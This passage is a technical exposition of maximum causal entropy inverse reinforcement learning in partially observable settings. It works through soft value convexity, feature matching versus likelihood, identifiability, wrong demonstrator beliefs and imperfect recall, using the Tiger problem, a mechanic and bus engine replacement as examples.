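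The same player is more likely to listen with two decisions left than with one. After one growl from the left, the probability of listening rises from 0.63 to 0.80, because a second growl from the left would make opening the right door a good choice.

### A curved value function

The soft value is convex in the belief, meaning that between any two beliefs, its graph lies on or below the straight line joining its values at those beliefs. This is because the soft value at a belief b is the value of the best complete plan for b, where a complete plan fixes the probability of each action after every possible sequence of future observations and actions. For a given plan, let α(s) be its expected reward plus λ times its expected entropy when the true state is s. The plan's value at b is then Σ_s b(s) α(s), which is linear in b, and a maximum of linear functions is convex.

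The same argument gives a stronger result for ordinary planning, where λ is zero. Randomising never helps an optimal player, so only deterministic plans matter, and with finitely many steps there are finitely many of them. The optimal value is therefore piecewise linear, which lets exact POMDP solvers store it exactly as a finite set of vectors α. With one decision left, the Tiger problem needs one vector for each of its three actions. With two decisions left there are 3 × 3² = 27 candidates, and with three there are 3 × 27² = 2,187, though the solver can discard any vector that is never the best.

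Soft values lose this finite description. The best plan is now a random one, and it changes with every small change in the belief. For a problem with two hidden states, let p be the belief in one of them. Differentiating the log-sum twice gives

V″(p) = Σ_a P(a | p) Q″(p, a) + (1/λ) Var_a[ Q′(p, a) ]

where the variance is taken over the modelled player's choice of action. With one decision left the Q-values are straight lines, so their second derivatives are zero. Their slopes in the Tiger problem are 11 for the right door, −11 for the left door and 0 for listening. All three actions have some probability of being chosen, so the variance is positive at every belief. At p = 0.5 it is about 2.9, even though the optimal value is completely flat there. With more decisions left, the Q-values are themselves convex and can only add to the curvature.

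The graph therefore has no straight segments, and no finite set of vectors can reproduce it, unless the hidden state affects every action's value equally, in which case the slopes never differ. A planner can still draw tangents to the curve at selected beliefs, as Delecki and colleagues do, but the tangents lie below the true value between those beliefs.

Exact solvers have a similar difficulty with the ordinary infinite-horizon value function, which is a limit of piecewise linear functions and may not be piecewise linear itself. But they can store each function in that sequence exactly, whereas they can't store the soft value function exactly even for the last decision.

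Convexity is useful because it restricts the shapes that an approximation should consider. In *Convex Is Back*, Koutas, Hettegger and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to estimate the ordinary value over beliefs, and either forced the estimate to be convex or penalised departures from convexity. This could substantially improve performance, especially under conditions not included in training. The Tiger problem is so simple that, with the best training settings, most networks found the optimal policy with or without this help. Koutas and colleagues then tested the successful networks with hearing that was more or less accurate than in training. For networks trained with 60%, 80% or 90% accurate hearing, convexity made no noticeable difference. Their explanation is that the beliefs at which the best action switches from listening to opening a door are very close together across these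 accuracy levels, so the networks had little to extrapolate. Soft values are also convex, so the same approach could be used for them, but Koutas and colleagues didn't test this.

### How far the soft value exceeds the optimal one

Soft values are larger than optimal values because they count entropy as well as reward. The excess has a simple limit. Let V* be the optimal value. The optimal policy is one of the candidates for the soft problem, and its entropy can't be negative, so the soft value is at least V*. In the other direction, no policy earns more reward than V*, and no choice among |A| actions has an entropy above log|A|. With T decisions left, this gives

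V*(b) ≤ V(b) ≤ V*(b) + λ log|A| · ( 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) )

Without discounting, the bracket is T, and over an infinite horizon with discounting it is 1/(1 − γ). Park, Shin and Yang (2022), in *Anderson Acceleration for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove the corresponding bound of γλ log|A| / (1 − γ) for the Q-values of a faster approximation, which assumes that the state becomes visible after the next action. The extra γ appears because a Q-value fixes the current action, so entropy counts only from the next one.

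In the two-decision Tiger game, the soft value at the start is log( e^0.256 + 2e^−4.576 ), or about 0.27. An optimal player would listen twice, for a total of −0.2. The gap is 0.47, well under the upper bound of 2 log 3 ≈ 2.2. But over an infinite horizon with γ = 0.95, the bound is about 22, more than twice the penalty for meeting the tiger, so it gives very little information at this temperature. The bound shrinks in proportion to λ, and in this sense the demonstrator becomes optimal as λ falls to zero.

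The same reasoning limits how much reward the modelled demonstrator gives up. Expected reward plus λ times entropy must be at least V*, so expected reward can't fall below V* by more than λ times the entropy. In the two-decision game, the modelled player earns −0.47 on average, which is 0.27 less than the optimal player.

The log|A| bound also means that the model's predictions depend on how the learner lists the actions. Suppose the learner records "listen with the left ear" and "listen with the right ear" as separate actions with identical effects. After one growl and with one decision left, the total probability of listening rises from 0.63 to 0.78, although the player's situation hasn't changed. The mechanic's learner must likewise decide whether two brands of battery count as one replacement action or two.

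The learner might avoid these oddities by computing ordinary optimal values and adding randomness only at the moment of choice. This makes little difference in the two-decision Tiger game, where the player would listen first with probability 0.976 instead of 0.984. Delecki and colleagues compared the two approaches on harder inference problems. In one, a pedestrian at a crossing either wants to avoid an oncoming car or doesn't care about it, and the learner has to tell which from the first ten steps. The simulated pedestrians followed a policy from an ordinary planner but acted at random half the time.

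Inference with soft values separated the two kinds of pedestrian much better than inference with ordinary values over a range of temperatures, even though the ordinary planner had generated the behaviour. A pedestrian who doesn't care about cars should walk straight across. With ordinary values, even one hesitation makes that goal look very improbable, while soft values allow for several ways of pursuing the same goal. In a grid world with two possible destinations, the advantage was smaller and appeared at low temperatures. At high temperatures both methods were no better than guessing, because the predicted behaviour is then nearly random whatever the goal.

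### What a growl is worth

Information keeps its value under this model because the demonstrator's later choices can depend on it. The recursion evaluates V at each belief an observation might produce, then averages the results. The player's belief is 0.5 before the growl and either 0.85 or 0.15 after it, with equal probability, so the average belief is still 0.5. Since V is convex, the average of its values at 0.85 and 0.15 is at least its value at 0.5. The same holds for any observation that doesn't disturb the state, because Bayes' rule makes the possible new beliefs average to the old one. If an action also changes the state, the comparison is with the same action followed by no observation.

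So free information never lowers the soft value. Soft value combines reward and entropy, and the table shows how one more growl changes each part when the player makes a single decision after hearing it. The figures leave out the penalty for listening.

| Growl | Gain for an optimal player | Gain in soft value | Change in expected reward | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First growl | 0 | 0.43 | −0.10 | +0.53 |
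| Second growl, after one from the left | 0.57 | 0.41 | +0.57 | −0.16 |

An optimal player with one decision left gains nothing from the first growl, because listening remains the best action at a belief of 0.85. The modelled player gains 0.43 in soft value, all of it from entropy. The growl makes a second action nearly as good as the best one, so the player can be less predictable without giving up much reward. The player's expected reward falls, because they become more likely to open a door when listening is still better.

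Unlike the first, the second growl can raise the player's belief to 0.97, where opening the right door is the best action. The gain in reward matches the optimal player's, and the entropy falls because the player has less reason to hesitate or gamble.

At a high temperature, information-gathering in the model can come partly from a preference for keeping options open, which a real player may not have. If the player listened only because a growl might lead to the prize, the model would predict the listening correctly but partly for the wrong reason, and the fitted weights would shift to compensate. The problem shrinks as the temperature falls. At λ = 1 in the original rewards, the first growl is worth less than a thousandth of the prize, almost exactly what it is worth to an optimal player.

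### Uncertain actions and uncertain states

Other researchers have added entropy to POMDPs for different purposes. Causal entropy measures only how random the demonstrator's choices are, not how unsure the demonstrator is about the state or how many different states the demonstrator visits.

In *How to Explore with Belief*, Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024) reward an agent for visiting the true states of the world as evenly as possible while it sees only partial observations. An agent can visit states evenly with very predictable actions, such as patrolling a building on a fixed route. Zamboni and colleagues warn that varied observations are a poor substitute for varied states, because the two can differ a lot when sensors are imperfect.

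Molloy and Nair (2021), in *Entropy-Regularized Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, go the other way and penalise uncertainty. Their controller minimises an ordinary cost plus two entropies. One is H(S | O, A), the uncertainty about the path of hidden states that remains once all the observations and actions are in. The other is H(O, A), which measures how much memory it takes to store the observations and actions. They show that the storage term splits in two:

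H(O, A) = H(O || A) + H(A || O)

The last term is the causal entropy that the learner maximises in the inverse problem. Here it is a penalty, so the best controller makes it zero by never randomising.

Molloy and Nair tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a known goal from an unknown cell in a 144-cell grid. Its sensors always detected an adjacent wall but also reported one that wasn't there 20% of the time. With both penalties applied, the robot kept close to the walls, where its readings were easy to predict. It spent an average of 26 steps away from the goal instead of 23, and the remaining uncertainty about its path fell by about two thirds.

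A small change to the Tiger game separates this kind of motive from the one in the maximum causal entropy model. Suppose the player makes only one decision and can walk away without penalty. Listening is then pointless, because no choice follows it, and the maximum causal entropy player is slightly more likely to walk away than to listen. A player who dislikes being unsure where the tiger is might listen anyway. One growl reduces that uncertainty from 0.69 to 0.42, in the same natural-log units as the soft values. If the player values each unit as much as the prize, the growl is worth 0.27, which is more than the 0.1 penalty for listening.

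A learner who saw many such players listen would have to conclude that they enjoy listening for its own sake. No choice of weights could express the real motive, reducing uncertainty, because an expected reward Σ_s b(s) r(s, a) is linear in the belief and uncertainty is not. Molloy and Nair found an exception when the two penalties have equal weight, because their nonlinear parts then cancel. For a controller that doesn't randomise, this leaves a fixed starting amount plus an ordinary penalty for each state and action, equal to the entropy of the next state and observation. If a demonstrator may be avoiding unpredictable situations, the learner can compute these entropies in advance and include them as a feature.

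## Estimating the reward and the demonstrator's model of the world

Soft values show how a demonstrator with given weights will behave. The learner does the reverse, using the record to estimate the weights θ that would produce it. This is easiest if the learner and the demonstrator both know every probability in the POMDP.

### Adjusting the weights until the features match

The learner starts from any weights and computes the policy they predict. It then compares two sets of feature totals. The demonstrated totals are averages over the N records,

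f̃ = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t Σ_s b_it(s) f(s, a_it)

where b_it is the belief that record i supports just before its action number t. The predicted totals are the same averages under the model's policy. To find them, the learner works forwards from the first decision and keeps track of how likely each history is. It then changes the weights by a small step:

θ ← θ + step × ( f̃ − E_θ[ Σ_t f̄(h_t, a_t) ] )

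If the demonstrator did more of something than the model predicts, its weight goes up.

Suppose the real player in a Tiger game with two decisions opens doors more readily than predicted by the weights from the last section (−0.1 for listening, 1 for the prize and −10 for the tiger).

| Average per game | Demonstrated | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listens | 1.50 | 1.62 | −0.12 |
| Prizes | 0.41 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
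| Tigers | 0.09 | 0.06 | +0.03 |

The learner therefore lowers the reward for listening, raises the reward for the prize and slightly reduces the penalty for the tiger, then computes a new policy and compares again.

These steps lead to the right place because they go downhill on a convex function. With λ = 1, the dual of the learner's problem is to minimise

g(θ) = E[ V_θ(h_1) ] − θ·f̃

For a fixed policy, expected reward plus entropy is linear in θ, so the soft value is convex in θ for the same reason that it is convex in the belief. Subtracting the linear term θ·f̃ gives g, which is therefore also convex, so any local minimum is a global one. The slope of g is the predicted totals minus the demonstrated ones, so the update moves against the slope. Gleave and Toyer describe the procedure as dual ascent, in which each round solves the forward problem completely for the policy and then takes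 a single step in the weights.

The minimum may not be unique. Listens, prizes and tigers always add up to two in this game, so adding the same amount to all three weights does not change the policy. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of inverse methods for travel behaviour, warns that such shifts are harmless only if the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. For example, a mechanic who can finish early would prolong the job if every action earned a bonus.

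The objective may also have no minimum at finite weights. If the record contains no mistakes of a certain kind, the weights can grow without limit, because only an infinitely strong preference would rule those mistakes out. The weight penalty that comes with approximate matching prevents this.

### The luck of the observations

Ziebart and colleagues write that, thanks to convexity, standard gradient methods converge to the maximum likelihood weights. This is true if the demonstrated totals average over everything the world might have done in response to the demonstrator. A finite record contains only what the world did do. To see the difference, write out the log-likelihood of the actions in one record:

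Σ_t [ Q_t(h_t, a_t) − V_t(h_t) ]

Add and subtract the value of the history that really came next, and most of the terms cancel in pairs, as they did in the proof of the worst-case guarantee:

θ·Σ_t f̄(h_t, a_t) − V_1(h_1) + Σ_t { E[ V_{t+1} | h_t, a_t ] − V_{t+1}(h_{t+1}) }

The first term is the return, the total reward in the record computed from the demonstrator's beliefs. The second subtracts the value at the start. The third measures luck, and is positive when the observations left the demonstrator worse off than expected. If the learner's model of the world is right, the luck term averages zero whatever the demonstrator does, so the expected log-likelihood is −g(θ), which is concave. In a single record, the luck term is a difference between convex functions of θ and can curve upward or downward.

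For example, a mechanic can either send a car away, which is worth 0, or run a free test that finds the fault half the time. If the test finds the fault, the mechanic either replaces the part, which is worth θ, or leaves it, which is worth 0. If the test finds nothing, the job ends. In the only recorded demonstration, the mechanic ran the test and found nothing.

The test has value Q = ½ log(1 + e^θ), so the log-likelihood of the record is Q − log(1 + e^Q). At θ = −4, 0 and 4, the log-likelihood is −0.69, −0.53 and −0.13. It is not concave in θ, because the middle value is below −0.41, the average of the other two.

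Feature matching and maximum likelihood move θ in opposite directions here. The record contains no replacements, so feature matching pushes θ towards minus infinity. The likelihood, however, rises with θ, because a mechanic who tests probably wants to replace something. Maximum likelihood makes better use of this record, because the lack of a replacement was bad luck and not the mechanic's choice. With many records, the two methods converge on the same answer.

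Two papers address whether the likelihood is concave when states are visible. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves that the maximum likelihood problem is the dual of the maximum entropy problem, and is therefore concave if the reward is linear in the weights. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) proves a similar duality but notes that the undiscounted likelihood of one real data set on bus engine replacement is non-concave. A learner who maximises the likelihood of a short record should therefore start from several sets of weights and compare the results.

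### Private reasons for acting

In the economists' version of the model, which Chang and colleagues extend to hidden states, the demonstrator always takes the best action. At each decision, every action a earns an extra reward ε(a) that only the demonstrator sees. For example, a mechanic might put off a repair because the right tool is on the other side of the garage.

The private rewards follow a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that ε is below x is exp(−e^−x). This choice makes the algebra work. The demonstrator picks the action with the largest Q(b, a) + ε(a), and since the private rewards are independent, the probability that even the largest of these is below x is

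Π_a exp( −e^(Q(b,a) − x) ) = exp( −e^−x Σ_a e^Q(b,a) )

The largest sum of Q(b, a) and private reward also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by log Σ_a exp Q(b, a). The average value of acting at belief b is therefore the soft value V(b), plus a constant that is zero if the private rewards average zero. The probability that action a has the largest sum is exp( Q(b, a) − V(b) ). Both formulas match the maximum causal entropy model at λ = 1.

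The entropy term is still present in this derivation. The demonstrator chooses an action with a low Q only when its private reward is large, and the average private reward of an action when it is chosen is −log P(a | b). Averaged over the demonstrator's choices, this is the entropy of the choice. Here the demonstrator collects private rewards that an observer mistakes for randomness, whereas in the other derivation it values randomness itself.

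Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, when states are visible, the two accounts give the same values, policy and distribution of data, so we can't distinguish them from any record of behavior. The same algebra applies when beliefs replace visible states. The choice of account still matters for judging the mechanic, because a repair that looks like a slip under one account may have had a good reason under the other.

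The equivalence depends on Chang and colleagues' assumption that a private reward doesn't help predict the next one, the hidden state or future observations. A mechanic who is tired all week violates the first part of this assumption, because tiredness one day predicts tiredness the next. A mechanic who smells burning rubber violates the second part, because the smell is inside information about the hidden state, and such information invalidates the learner's beliefs.

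### Fitting the world and the reward

If the learner doesn't know how the world works, it can estimate that from the same records. Let ψ stand for the unknown probabilities of the POMDP. For any guess at ψ the learner can compute the beliefs along each record by Bayes' rule, and the log-likelihood has two parts:

Σ_t log P_ψ(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) + Σ_t log P_{θ,ψ}(a_t | h_t)

The first part measures how well the model predicts observations, and the second measures how well it predicts actions. They correspond to the factors P(O || A) and P(A || O) from earlier, except that the learner now has to estimate both.

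The weights appear only in the second part, which suggests a shortcut. Chang and colleagues first choose ψ to maximise the observation part alone. They then hold ψ fixed, compute the beliefs, and improve θ by gradient ascent on the action part, solving the soft recursion again after each step. At each recorded decision, the gradient is

∇Q(b_t, a_t) − Σ_a P(a | b_t) ∇Q(b_t, a)

With a linear reward, ∇Q(b, a) is the expected total of each feature, under the model, from taking action a at belief b and following the policy afterwards. The log-likelihood gradient therefore compares the feature totals the demonstrator could expect from the chosen action with those they could expect before choosing.

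If the steps are small enough, the smallest squared gradient found in K steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/K. The learner therefore gets close to a point where the likelihood is flat, but since the likelihood needn't be concave, that point may be only a local maximum. When the reward is linear, the step size that guarantees this convergence shrinks with the cube of 1 − γ. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 makes the permitted steps roughly a thousand times smaller, though larger ones may work in practice. The guarantee applies when the learner solves the soft recursion exactly at every step.

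The shortcut loses some information, because actions also provide evidence about ψ, such as how well a Tiger player hears. It also assumes that the demonstrator's model of the world is the one the observations support. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one. They add that methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without ever estimating ψ, implicitly make the same assumption.

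### What the records can't settle

Suppose the learner has unlimited records and both parts of the likelihood fit perfectly. Chang and colleagues show that the reward and the hidden dynamics are still not unique in general. They become unique if the learner already knows five things:

- the demonstrator's initial belief
- the number of hidden states
- the discount factor γ
- the distribution of the private rewards
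- the rewards of one reference action in every hidden state

If the horizon is finite, the learner must also know the value of the reference action at the end.

The last item on the list deals with an ambiguity that no amount of data removes. For example, a fleet manager decides each month whether to replace a bus engine that is in good or bad condition. We could add to the manager's reward a payment of γk whenever the engine will be bad next month, and a charge of k whenever it is bad now. After discounting, the charge a month later exactly cancels each payment. No plan gains or loses relative to any other, so the manager behaves the same for every k. If the learner knows the true rewards for replacing an engine in good and in bad condition, only k = 0 is possible.

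Rawat and Rust warn that rewards which fit the same behaviour can give different predictions once the world changes. In a POMDP, whether they do depends on which part of the world changes. The payments above depend only on the engine's condition, so they still cancel if inspections become more accurate. They don't cancel if engines become more durable, because the learner calculated them from the old failure rate. A learner with the wrong k can therefore predict how the manager would respond to more accurate inspections, but not to more durable engines.

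Partial observability usually removes one ambiguity in the reward. If states are visible, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability fits any behaviour perfectly. With hidden states, expected reward must be linear in the belief. The logarithms of the action probabilities rarely are, so this trivial reward is usually unavailable.

Chang and colleagues state that two periods of data are enough to identify the hidden dynamics, given the initial belief and the number of states, unless the dynamics are so degenerate that the new belief doesn't depend on the old one. This can only work if different records start from different known beliefs. With two hidden states, two observations and two actions, their general model has 24 free probabilities, but two periods of data from a single starting belief provide at most 20 numbers.

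If the initial belief is unknown, longer records can compensate. Chang and colleagues prove that the initial belief's influence fades as evidence accumulates, under a condition that holds when the hidden state keeps changing. The condition fails for a Tiger player who only listens, because the tiger never moves. A player who starts out certain that the tiger is on the left stays certain whatever they hear.

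### Replacing bus engines

The standard test case in this literature is Harold Zurcher's decisions about when to replace the engines in a fleet of buses. Rust modelled these decisions in 1987 with cumulative mileage as a visible state. Chang and colleagues add the engine's condition, good or bad, as a hidden state. The manager sees the mileage, infers the condition from it, and each month chooses between regular maintenance and a new engine.

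The first test of the method used simulated data from 3,000 buses over 100 months. The data included only mileage, actions and initial beliefs. Every estimated probability was within 0.006 of its true value, and every estimated reward parameter was within 0.012. Withholding the initial beliefs hardly changed the estimates. Even with eight months of data, uncertainty about the initial belief changed the estimated dynamics by less than 0.1 in total.

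Rust's model, fitted to the same simulated data, had a log-likelihood of −301,750, compared with −262,973 for the POMDP. Over 300,000 bus-months, this difference means that each month's events were typically about 14% more probable under the POMDP than under Rust's model. The comparison favors the POMDP because the data were generated from it.

The real data came from the buses in Rust's fleet with 1975 GMC engines. In these records, a bus that covered few miles one month tended to cover few the next, which a model based only on cumulative mileage can't explain. The POMDP reached a log-likelihood of −3,819, compared with −4,495 for Rust's model. Chang and colleagues report this as a 17.7% improvement, which is the difference of 676 divided by 3,819; dividing by Rust's figure instead gives 15%. The difference itself is more informative than either percentage, and it is far too large to come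 from the POMDP's few extra parameters.

It is less clear what we can infer about the manager from the improvement. The total covers both mileage and replacements, and Chang and colleagues don't report the two separately. Replacements are rare, while every month has a mileage figure, so much of the gain may come from predicting how far buses travel.

The hidden state is also inferred by fitting the data, so it may not represent engine condition. Buses in the state labelled "bad" cover less distance. The paper suggests that the company gave worse engines lighter routes, but the state could equally reflect the routes alone.

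The estimated rewards partly support the paper's reading. For an engine with 300,000 miles, the perceived maintenance cost is about $28 a month in good condition and $120 in bad condition, in 1985 dollars. The first figure is very uncertain, with a standard error as large as the estimate. Since the rewards of a reference action weren't known here either, the estimates rely on assumed cost formulas, in which a replacement costs the same in either condition and maintenance costs rise in proportion to mileage.

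### A wrong belief or an unusual reward

Now suppose the demonstrator's model of the world is wrong. The learner can still estimate how the world really works from the observations, but it can infer the demonstrator's model only from the actions, and it needs those same actions to infer the reward.

Two Tiger players each have one decision left, at the same temperature as before, λ = 10. The first has the usual rewards, 10 for the prize and −100 for the tiger, but thinks growls come from the correct side 95% of the time, when the true figure is 85%. The second knows the true figure but has unusual rewards, about 26 for the prize and −116 for the tiger. Both lose 1 for listening. The table gives the probability that each opens the right door.

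| Growls heard | Overconfident player | Player with unusual rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| One from the left | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Two from the left | 0.74 | 0.90 |

If each record contains at most one growl, the players act identically, even in how often they make the rare mistake of opening the left door, so no number of such records can distinguish them. A learner that assumes the players' beliefs are correct will conclude that the overconfident player cares more than twice as much about the prize as they do.

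This happens because expected reward is linear in the belief. After no growl or one growl, the overconfident player's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.05, 0.5 or 0.95, while the other player's is 0.15, 0.5 or 0.85. A straight line maps one set onto the other, so a change in the rewards can make up for the difference. A second growl from the left takes the beliefs to 0.997 and 0.970, which are off that line. The overconfident player was already nearly certain, so they gain much less from the second growl than the other player does.

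More varied situations can therefore help, but in this example only because the learner knows what form the players' mistake takes. If players could hold any belief after each sequence of growls, each new sequence would add another unknown belief along with the new evidence. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* makes the same point about travellers, whose learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out.

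### Inferring what someone expects to happen

One approach is to estimate the beliefs first, in tasks where the reward is already known. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) does this for people who see the state but misjudge what their actions will do. The learner gives the person tasks with known goals and looks for an internal model that makes the recorded actions likely under soft values. It then uses that model to infer what the person wants in a new task.

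A single known task isn't enough to identify the demonstrator's internal model. If someone is trying to reach a target, the learner can explain anything they do by supposing that they expect every action to take them straight there. With several targets, one internal model has to explain all the routes. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the internal model so that the person expects each action to have the real effect of some available action, perhaps the wrong one. For example, someone might press left and expect the result of pressing right. In a simulated grid world, more tasks made the estimates more accurate, and so did this restriction when the internal model was close to reality.

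Reddy and colleagues then tested whether learning the demonstrator's internal model helps to infer rewards. Their simulated demonstrators planned well but were badly wrong about how their actions worked. Ordinary maximum causal entropy estimation, which assumes that demonstrators are right about this, failed to recover their rewards. The same method recovered accurate rewards when it used the internal model learned from tasks with known rewards. A third method estimated the rewards and the internal model at the same time, without such tasks. It did better than chance but much worse than learning the internal model first.

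In a second study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites gave the learner nine tasks with known goals. Players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the internal model that best explained their actions had a slower game speed than the real game. The researchers then added an assistant that replaced each action with the one whose real effect came closest to what the player seemed to expect.

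With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. This suggests that the method captured something about their intentions. It is weaker evidence about their beliefs, because the assistant also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which would probably help any player. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too demanding.

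In a POMDP, the internal model also includes how observations arise and what the demonstrator believed at the start. The same approach could still work. For example, the learner could offer the Tiger player small bets of known value on where the tiger is, to find out how much the player trusts a growl.

Recent work in economics uses settings where the reward is fairly obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong, which assumes that a server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given that reward, the choice of where to serve is evidence about the server's beliefs. The study attributes the servers' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs about their chances. In a 2025 study by Mu and colleagues, laboratory subjects performed worse than they could have because their beliefs departed from Bayes' rule. A learner who computes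 the demonstrator's beliefs by Bayes' rule could therefore misestimate them.

Inverse rational control estimates the reward and the internal model jointly, but its estimates are only as good as its assumptions about the form of each. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers all the world models, rewards included, that are compatible with an agent's behaviour, rather than choosing one, and examines which actions the agent might take if the environment changed. For the two Tiger players, a learner who had seen only single growls could use the same approach to predict that the player opens the right door after a second growl with probability either 0.74 or 0.90.

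## Why the demonstrator must not forget

The overconfident Tiger player misjudged how reliable the growls were, but remembered every one of them. Ziebart and colleagues' model requires this kind of memory, called perfect recall. At each decision, the demonstrator must still know everything it observed at earlier decisions, except observations that are irrelevant to the current one. An observation is irrelevant if it adds no information about later rewards beyond what the demonstrator still knows.

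Game theorists use a stricter definition, which goes back to Kuhn's work in 1953 and makes no exception for irrelevant facts. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, state it in terms of information sets, which are groups of situations that a player can't tell apart. A player's experience is the sequence of information sets they have been in and actions they have taken. The player has perfect recall if all the situations in any one information set come with the same experience.

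The exception matters for a demonstrator who acts on beliefs. A Tiger player who keeps only the belief can't tell whether the last three growls came in the order left-left-right or left-right-left. This player has forgotten something under the game theorists' definition but has perfect recall under Ziebart and colleagues' definition, because the order of the growls gives no further information about the tiger once the belief is known. A player who remembers only the latest growl lacks perfect recall under both definitions.

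### A forgotten bit

A demonstrator sees a bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and takes action 1, which is also 0 or 1. The demonstrator then forgets the bit and remembers only action 1 when choosing action 2. The reward is θ if action 2 equals the bit. Action 1 has no reward of its own, but the demonstrator can use it to record the bit.

Let p be the probability that action 1 copies the bit, and q the probability that action 2 copies action 1. Action 2 is right if the demonstrator copies both times or reverses both times. At λ = 1, expected reward plus causal entropy is therefore

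J(p, q) = θ [ pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ] + h(p) + h(q)

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). At the best policy, small changes in p or q can't help, so both derivatives are zero:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = θ(2q − 1)

log( q / (1 − q) ) = θ(2p − 1)

Choosing at random, with p = q = ½, always satisfies these equations. To find other solutions, let u = 2p − 1 and v = 2q − 1, so the equations become u = tanh(θv/2) and v = tanh(θu/2). For positive θ, u > v would imply v > u, so u and v must be equal, and both equations reduce to u = tanh(θu/2). The right-hand side has slope θ/2 at u = 0 and flattens away from 0, so there are nonzero solutions only if θ is above 2.

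Up to θ = 2, then, the random policy is best. Above 2 there are two better policies, which are equally good. Here they are for θ = 3, with the policy halfway between them:

| Policy | p | q | Chance that action 2 is right | Entropy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually copy, both times | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 3.12 |
| Usually reverse, both times | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 3.12 |
| Halfway between | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 2.89 |

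A demonstrator who still remembers the bit does not need a note. The only optimal policy takes action 1 at random and gets action 2 right with probability e^θ / (1 + e^θ). At θ = 3, this probability is about 0.95 and the policy's value is log 2 + log(1 + e^3), or about 3.74.

### Working backwards from a decision that depends on the past

To work backwards, the learner has to start with action 2. Copying action 1 is worth θp, because the note is right with probability p. But the learner doesn't know p yet, and the best p depends on q.

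With perfect recall this circle never forms, because the demonstrator's earlier policy cancels out of the belief. Here it doesn't cancel. The demonstrator's memory fits two histories, one for each value of the bit, and their action probabilities differ. If action 1 was 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(bit = 1 | action 1 = 1) = ½p / ( ½p + ½(1 − p) ) = p

so the belief is simply the earlier policy. Piccione and Rubinstein describe the general pattern. Without perfect recall, the value of a choice depends on what the player believes about their own earlier behaviour.

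Checking one decision at a time is also no longer a reliable test of a policy. Suppose the demonstrator earns an extra 0.1 if action 1 equals the bit. At θ = 3, the copying policy is now worth 3.21 and the reversing policy 3.12. But a demonstrator who uses the reversing policy gains nothing by changing either action alone, because changing the note would mislead the person reading it. Piccione and Rubinstein give a similar example, in which a player who forgets their first move can get stuck with the worse of two conventions.

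A learner could try to resolve this circular dependence by guessing p, computing q from it, recomputing p from q, and repeating. In the original game with θ = 3, a first guess of p = 0.6 leads to the copying policy, and a first guess of p = 0.4 leads to the reversing policy.

### Averaging two policies

With perfect recall, the learner's problem is convex in the products P(A || O). Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, uses products of this kind to solve games with perfect recall. Let x(h, a) be the product of all the demonstrator's own action probabilities up to and including action a after history h. The x values describe a valid policy if they are non-negative, add up to 1 at the first decision, and satisfy

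Σ_a x(h_t, a) = x(h_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

at every later one. These conditions are linear, so the average of two valid sets of x values is also valid.

Averaging two policies here means tossing a coin at the start and following one of them throughout. Kuhn's theorem, as presented in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025), guarantees that a player with perfect recall can produce the same behaviour without the initial toss, by randomising separately at each decision. The player can do this because they remember their past actions and can infer from them which policy the coin would probably have chosen.

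Suppose the coin selects between always copying and always reversing. Action 1 is then random, and action 2 is always right. A demonstrator who remembers the bit can do this without a coin, by choosing action 1 at random and then giving the bit as action 2. A forgetful demonstrator can't, because if their action 1 is random, they can't infer the bit from it, and action 2 is right only half the time.

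Forgetting adds a condition on the x values. If the demonstrator confuses two histories, the ratio x(h_t, a) / x(h_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) must be the same after both. This condition isn't linear, and the average of two sets of x values that satisfy it can violate it, so writing the problem in terms of x no longer makes it convex.

Ziebart and colleagues ran into a related problem in their three-agent chase game. When the learner must estimate all the agents' policies and rewards together, the matching conditions contain products of different agents' probabilities. They updated one agent's policy at a time and accepted that the result might not be optimal.

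### Behaviour that no weights explain

The exponential form of the policy depends on strong duality, meaning that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. Ziebart and colleagues derive strong duality from convexity and Slater's condition, which here requires a policy that matches the features and gives every action nonzero probability. If both hold, there are weights for which the policy that matches the features is also the best policy.

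If the demonstrator forgets, such weights may not exist. Suppose the learner records how often action 2 is right and how often action 1 equals the bit, and gives each a weight. The demonstrator's action 1 copies the bit 90% of the time, and its action 2 copies action 1 96% of the time. The only weights under which this demonstrator has nothing to gain from small changes to its policy are 3.97 for getting action 2 right and −1.46 for an action 1 that equals the bit.

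But with these weights, the demonstrator would do better to reverse its policy. A policy that copies the bit 10% of the time, and then copies action 1 only 4% of the time, is right as often and has the same entropy. It incurs the penalty of 1.46 in 10% of games instead of 90%, so it scores 1.17 higher on average. So no weights make the recorded policy the best one, although it matches its own features and gives every action some probability.

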